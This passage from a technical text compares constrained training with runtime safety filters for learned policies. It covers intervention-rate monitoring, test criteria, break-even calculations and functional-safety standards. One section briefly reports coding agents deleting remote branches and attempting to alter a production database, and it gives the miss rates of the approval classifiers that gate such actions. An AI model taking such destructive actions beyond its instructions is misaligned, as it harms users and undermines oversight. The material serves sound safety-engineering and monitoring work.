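After deployment, the operator can keep testing the budget by recording costs. Suppose a fleet has a budget of 0.01 collisions per trip and makes 1,000 trips a week. A policy exactly on budget has ten collisions a week on average. If the operator investigates any week with 20 or more, such a policy will be investigated by chance about once in five and a half years. If the collision rate doubles, each week has a 53% chance of triggering an investigation, so the operator usually finds out within two weeks. Counting harms is too slow when they are severe and rare, so the operator has to watch for near misses instead.

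A filter's intervention rate can give an early sign of trouble. It can rise because the policy or the environment has changed or a sensor has drifted, often before anything has gone wrong, as with Haroon and colleagues' lighter pendulum. Operators can set alarm levels from the rate in normal use. If 20 episodes a day normally contain an intervention, chance alone rarely takes the count outside the range from 7 to 33. Counting episodes is better than counting individual interventions, because interventions come in bursts.

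An unusually low intervention rate also needs investigation, since a disconnected filter never intervenes. If the filter normally intervenes 20 times a day, a day with no interventions is almost certainly due to a fault. If it normally intervenes only three times a day, such a day happens by chance about one day in 20, so the operator needs to count over a longer period or test the filter directly. One direct test is to park the robot, disable its motors, send the filter an unsafe command and confirm that the filter blocks it.

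Some false assumptions do not show up in the intervention rate. On a wet floor, the braking robot's filter acts at the same distance as on a dry one, so the rate looks normal until the robot hits the wall. Operators therefore also need to check the assumptions behind the guarantee by logging both measured and predicted deceleration, disagreement between sensors, the slowest response time, and every occasion when the filter found no permitted action.

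| Failure | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost exceeds the budget | New episodes of the finished policy, with the number fixed in advance | The 95% upper bound on the mean is within the budget |
| Rare, very large costs | Rule of three with a maximum cost, or importance sampling | The bound stays within the budget when it allows for the largest possible cost |
| The mix of conditions changes | Mean cost measured separately in each condition | The average is within the budget for every mix the operator expects |
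| The filter's logic is wrong | Proof or model checking, and comparison of the proved model with the installed software | The proof covers every allowed action, and the two programs never disagree |
| The written limit omits a harm | Independent review of harmful outcomes | The limit forbids every outcome on the list |
| The model of motion is too optimistic | Comparison with logged data that includes extreme manoeuvres | Every recorded next state is within the predicted range, with a margin |
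| A sensor or actuator fails | Fault injection, including long and repeated faults | No violation up to the assumed fault size, and a safe stop beyond it |
| No safe action is available | Search of the safe set, mainly near its boundary | No counterexample, or a proof that none exists |
| The filter answers too late | Timing analysis and runs under the heaviest load | The longest response is within the deadline, or a timer triggers the fallback |
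| A command avoids the filter | Forbidden commands along every route and in every mode | The filter blocks all of them |
| The policy depends on the filter | Matched runs with the filter on and off | The failure rate without the filter is acceptable wherever the filter might be absent |
| Conditions drift during use | Intervention rate, and logs of the assumed quantities | Counts stay within their normal range, and no assumption is broken |

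## Choosing the method for a given constraint

The short arguments for constrained training and for filtering are both unsound as stated. Testing their premises shows what a designer needs to know about a constraint before choosing between the two methods.

### The argument for filtering

1. A single violation of this limit would be intolerable.
2. A budget on average cost permits violations.
3. A runtime filter forbids them.
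4. Therefore, use a filter.

Taken literally, the first premise would also rule out filters, because no protective device works every time. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the general standard IEC 61508, sets the lowest failure rate that engineers may claim for a single safety system. The limit is one dangerous failure per 100,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act), or one per billion hours for systems in frequent or continuous use. A designer who calls a violation intolerable therefore still has to say how rare it must be.

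Once the designer has named a rate, a small enough budget can meet it too. If the cost counts violations, then by Markov's inequality the chance of any violation in an episode is at most the budget. With a budget of one violation per million trips, the chance of a bad trip is at most one in a million. This reply is correct, and it removes the sharp contrast between the second and third premises.

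Its weakness is the evidence it demands. By the rule of three, engineers need 3 million trips without a violation to show that a policy meets that budget, and they have to start again whenever they retrain it. A filter lets them split the claim in two:

P(violation on a trip) = P(policy proposes an unsafe action) × P(filter fails on such a trip)

If the policy makes an unsafe proposal on at most 1 in 1,000 trips and the filter fails in at most 1 in 1,000 interventions, the product of the two rates is at most one in a million. About 3,700 trips without an unsafe proposal and 3,700 successful interventions are enough to show that both rates are this low, with 95% confidence overall. Engineers can stage the interventions on a test track, as long as the staged emergencies resemble the ones the policy gets into. The reduction in testing is a better reason to filter than the one in the original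 argument.

The third premise holds only for some limits, and only while the filter's assumptions are true. Harmful advice, for example, may be intolerable, but no filter is guaranteed to detect it. The argument must therefore also assume that a program can detect a breach before it happens and that a safe alternative action is available.

### The argument for training

1. Nobody can state this limit, or model the system, exactly.
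2. A filter's proof needs an exact limit and an exact model.
3. The proof therefore does not apply.
4. Therefore, train the policy to respect the limit.

The first premise combines two different problems: uncertainty about the constraint and uncertainty about the system. The braking robot's designers can state exactly that it must not hit the wall, even if they don't know how slippery the floor is. The second premise is false for the system model, because the proof needs only a worst-case model, such as one that assumes the weakest possible braking.

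A vague limit is harder to enforce, but designers can sometimes enforce a stricter, exact rule instead. For example, a robot that can't reliably recognise people can keep clear of every object, and an agent that can't judge whether an email is appropriate can save it as a draft for a person to send. If every such rule blocks too much useful work, designers can't prove that the system will stay within the limit.

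When nobody can state the limit exactly, constrained training and filtering both rely on learned judgement, so the designer has to compare their error rates and costs. A filter without a proven guarantee can still stop most violations, as output classifiers do, while the cost model used in training can misjudge harm.

### Six questions, in order

The failed premises lead to six questions. Their order matters because an early answer can settle the choice or change what the later questions mean.

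1. Is the limit a rate or a ban? No single action can break a rate, so constrained training is the natural method. A cap on a running total counts as a ban, because a program can check whether the next action would exceed it.

2. Can a program recognise a breach before the act? If so, a filter may be able to give a hard guarantee. If only a trained model can judge, the filter will make mistakes, and its value depends on how many.

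3. Are there a trusted model and a fallback? Software can often fall back on doing nothing, but an aircraft can't. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) counts a situation as covered only if the monitor can detect the danger and the recovery function can deal with it. If the monitor works in 95% of situations and the recovery function in 90%, coverage may be as low as 85%. A person is a weak fallback. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator fails to act correctly on about one demand in ten, or one in 100 at best.

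4. Can the operator undo the damage? If so, a budget with good monitoring may be enough. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* recommends soft limits for preferences and for breaches that a system can recover from, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit.

5. How often will conditions change? A budget applies to one mix of conditions, so a lasting change calls for new tests and perhaps retraining. A filter works in every condition its model includes, but a change outside the model can defeat it on every trip. If the limit itself changes often, a filter has the advantage, since raising a spending cap only means editing a number.

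6. What does a needless block cost? A filter that makes mistakes has to prevent enough harm to pay for the useful actions it stops.

### The break-even point

Suppose a policy makes 10,000 proposals, one of them unsafe. The filter misses 1% of unsafe actions, so it prevents 0.99 violations on average. It also wrongly blocks 0.5% of the 9,999 safe actions, or about 50. It therefore pays for itself if one violation costs more than about 50 needless blocks. In general, the break-even ratio is

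cost of a violation / cost of a needless block = f(1 − p) / (p(1 − m))

where p is the share of proposals that are unsafe, m the share of unsafe actions the filter misses, and f the share of safe actions it blocks. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Unsafe proposals | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked | Approximate break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 50 |
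| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.5% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.05% | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 500 |

The miss rate has little effect on the ratio a filter needs to be worth installing. A filter that misses half of all unsafe actions needs a ratio only twice as high as one that misses 1%, but it lets through 50 times as many violations. A filter can therefore easily be worth installing and still leave the system too dangerous to use.

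Training the policy makes the filter harder to justify. If training cuts unsafe proposals from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, the break-even ratio rises from 50 to 5,000. Training can offset some of this increase by teaching the policy to avoid safe actions that the filter would block by mistake.

Comparing a filter only with no filter can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a more lenient setting blocks 0.05% of safe actions and misses 10% of unsafe ones. It is better than no filter if a violation is more than about 6 times as bad as a needless block. The stricter setting adds 45 needless blocks per 10,000 proposals and prevents only 0.09 more violations, so it is better than the lenient one only if a violation is more than about 500 times as bad. Between those two ratios, the lenient setting is the best of the three options.

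Anthropic uses such a filter in its coding agent, Claude Code, where classifiers decide whether to approve the agent's actions. Anthropic has logged incidents in which one agent misread an instruction and deleted remote code branches, and another tried to alter a production database. According to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, the classifiers wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real requests and missed 17% of 52 overeager actions.

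If 1 action in 10,000 is overeager, the break-even ratio is about 48. Because 52 actions are a small sample, the true miss rate could be from roughly 8% to 30%, but the ratio stays between 43 and 57 across that range. If a needless block wastes one minute of an engineer's time, the filter saves time overall when the average overeager action takes more than about 48 minutes to fix. Restoring a deleted branch may take less than that, while repairing a production database could take far longer.

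The tradeoff changes if the alternative is human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that the classifier replaces prompts that interrupt the user. It avoids nearly all the interruptions of a prompt for every action, so the choice depends on whether it lets through more harmful actions than a user who has to approve hundreds of prompts a day.

The formula assigns every violation the same cost and ignores the cost of running the filter. If the filter tends to miss the most harmful actions, the designer should use the average cost of the violations it catches, which is lower than the average for all violations.

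### Six limits

| Limit | Rate or ban | Recognisable before the act | Fallback | Can the operator undo the damage? | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average energy use | rate | no | none needed | yes, by paying for more energy | training |
| Contact with a person | ban | mostly, from distance and speed | stop | no | filter |
| An agent's monthly spending | ban on exceeding a total | yes | buy nothing | partly, through refunds | filter |
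| Valid output format | ban | yes | another token, or no answer | usually, by retrying | filter |
| Harmful advice | ban | only by judgement | refuse | no | both |
| Equal approval rates | rate | only over a run of decisions | reverse a decision | partly, by reviewing cases | training |

Constrained training suits a limit on a delivery robot's average energy use, because a single trip can use twice the average without breaking the limit. But the robot must also never run out of charge on the way, and this requirement applies to every trip, so it calls for a filter. If the next delivery takes at most 25 watt-hours and the drive from there to the charger takes at most 30, the filter should allow the delivery only if the battery has at least 55 watt-hours left.

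To prevent contact with a person, the filter should keep the robot clear of all objects and limit its speed near blind corners. If someone could step out 0.9 m ahead and the robot brakes at 2 m/s², it can drive at no more than 1.9 m/s, and less if it takes time to react. Training can teach the robot to choose emptier routes and slow down smoothly. This approach assumes that stopping is safe, which is true in a warehouse but not in a motorway lane.

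An agent's spending cap needs a filter that counts both payments and reservations. Needless blocks do the most harm late in the month, when the cap may stop a payment the user wants, so the filter should ask the user instead of refusing. Training can help the agent avoid these blocks if its input includes the remaining budget. If the company cares only about average spending across hundreds of agents, the limit is a rate, and a cap on each agent is stricter than necessary.

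Developers can enforce an output format with either of two filters, a validator or a mask. A validator that rejects invalid objects is enough if the calling software can handle an occasional missing answer. If every call must return a valid object, the developer needs a mask that enforces the whole schema, though correct values still depend on training.

Preventing harmful advice requires both methods, and how strict the classifier should be depends on how bad needless refusals are. Anthropic measured a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals from its Constitutional Classifiers. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 would otherwise draw a harmful answer, and the classifier misses 5% of those answers. The classifier is then worth using only if one harmful answer is at least as bad as about 400 needless refusals. That is easily true of instructions for a weapon but probably not of a rude joke, so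 the two need different thresholds.

A requirement for equal approval rates does not clearly call for training, because a filter can take more than one decision into account. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes filters that monitor a run of decisions and override some of them, so that the rates over that run meet the limit at the lowest total intervention cost. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a hiring example in which the acceptance rates of two groups may differ by at most 20 percentage points. In the first 1,000 decisions, the rates are 50% for group A and 35% for group B. In the next 1,000, a filter that counts both batches together can allow rates of 50% and 72%. The gap in the second batch alone is 22 points, but group B's high rate there offsets its low rate in the first.

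*Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) distinguishes fairness during the run from fairness in the long run. Its tests on criminal-justice, income and credit data used ranges of ±15 and ±7.5 percentage points.

These shields suit a law or contract that limits the gap measured over a fixed period. Training is better if the aim is a policy with equal underlying rates, although longer periods reduce a shield's needless overrides. In the earlier lending example, an even-handed policy exceeds the five-point limit in 44% of periods with 100 applicants per group, but in only about 2.5% of periods with 1,000 per group.

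### Systems that need both methods

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* recommends using soft penalties in training and hard filters at runtime. It also reports that filtering reduced the experience needed to reach a safety threshold by 30–60% on a pendulum task and a car-following task. The advice suits physical limits, such as those on contact with a person, but not limits on rates.

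When a system uses both constrained training and a filter, the safety claim should rest on the one whose failures engineers can bound. For contact with a person, that is the filter. Training then keeps emergencies rare, which matters because even a filter that fails in only 1 emergency in 1,000 will fail often if the policy causes thousands of them. For harmful advice, neither method is enough to support the claim alone. The developer has to measure how often harmful answers get past both while testers try to elicit them.

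As with output classifiers, engineers must measure the filter's failure rate on cases where the policy has already gone wrong. Suppose the policy and the filter use the same camera, and on 1 trip in 100,000 a fault blinds both and causes a collision. Engineers who test the two separately with a working camera might estimate 1 collision per million trips, but the true rate would be about 11 per million. HSE expects protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, and asks engineers to account for shared components and power supplies.

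### What engineering standards require

IEC 61508 divides safety functions into four integrity levels by how often they may fail dangerously. For a function that acts rarely, which the UK's Health and Safety Executive defines as no more than once a year, level 1 allows between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so the strictest limit at level 4 is 1 in 100,000. Most filters on learned policies act far more than once a year, so the standard's hourly limits apply to them instead. These range from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at the loosest end of level 1 to one in a billion hours at the strictest end of level 4.

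A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm such a rate by testing. IEC also accepts that engineers cannot in general calculate how likely design mistakes are, so its draft lets them claim the target rate if they have met all the requirements for avoiding and controlling such mistakes. A wrong assumption in a filter's proof is a design mistake, so the claimed rate partly reflects confidence in how the engineers worked.

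The standards also discourage basing a strong claim on the policy alone. Under HSE's guidance, a control system in continuous use becomes safety-related once its operator relies on it to fail less than once in 100,000 hours. An operator who made that claim for a trained policy would have to justify the policy as a safety system. The IEC draft sorts AI software into three classes. It covers the first, covers the second only with extra requirements from a separate specification, and does not list the third in its scope. A conventional filter avoids this problem because the operator can make the claim for the filter instead. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024) includes this arrangement, in which non-AI safety functions protect AI-controlled equipment.

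The current edition of IEC 61508 is still the second, published in 2010. Voting on the third edition of Part 1 closed on November 13, 2026, according to IEC's 2026 project record, and The 61508 Association expects that edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. ISO/IEC's specification for AI, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is also unfinished. The comment period on a draft of its third part closed in April 2026.

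For aircraft, ASTM's standard F3269 describes runtime filtering. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. The committee wrote it mainly for drones, to allow functions that engineers cannot certify by traditional methods, including machine learning. A safety assessment determines how dangerous a failure of the uncertified function would be, and therefore how rigorously engineers must develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. Developers can then upgrade the uncertified function with fewer changes to the aircraft's approval.

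ASTM treats any departure from the defined bounds as a failure of the runtime system, whatever the uncertified function did. Designers may use the system only in situations it covers, and should specify an acceptable rate of false alarms. The standard also advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function, so developers who use a filter should still train the policy well.
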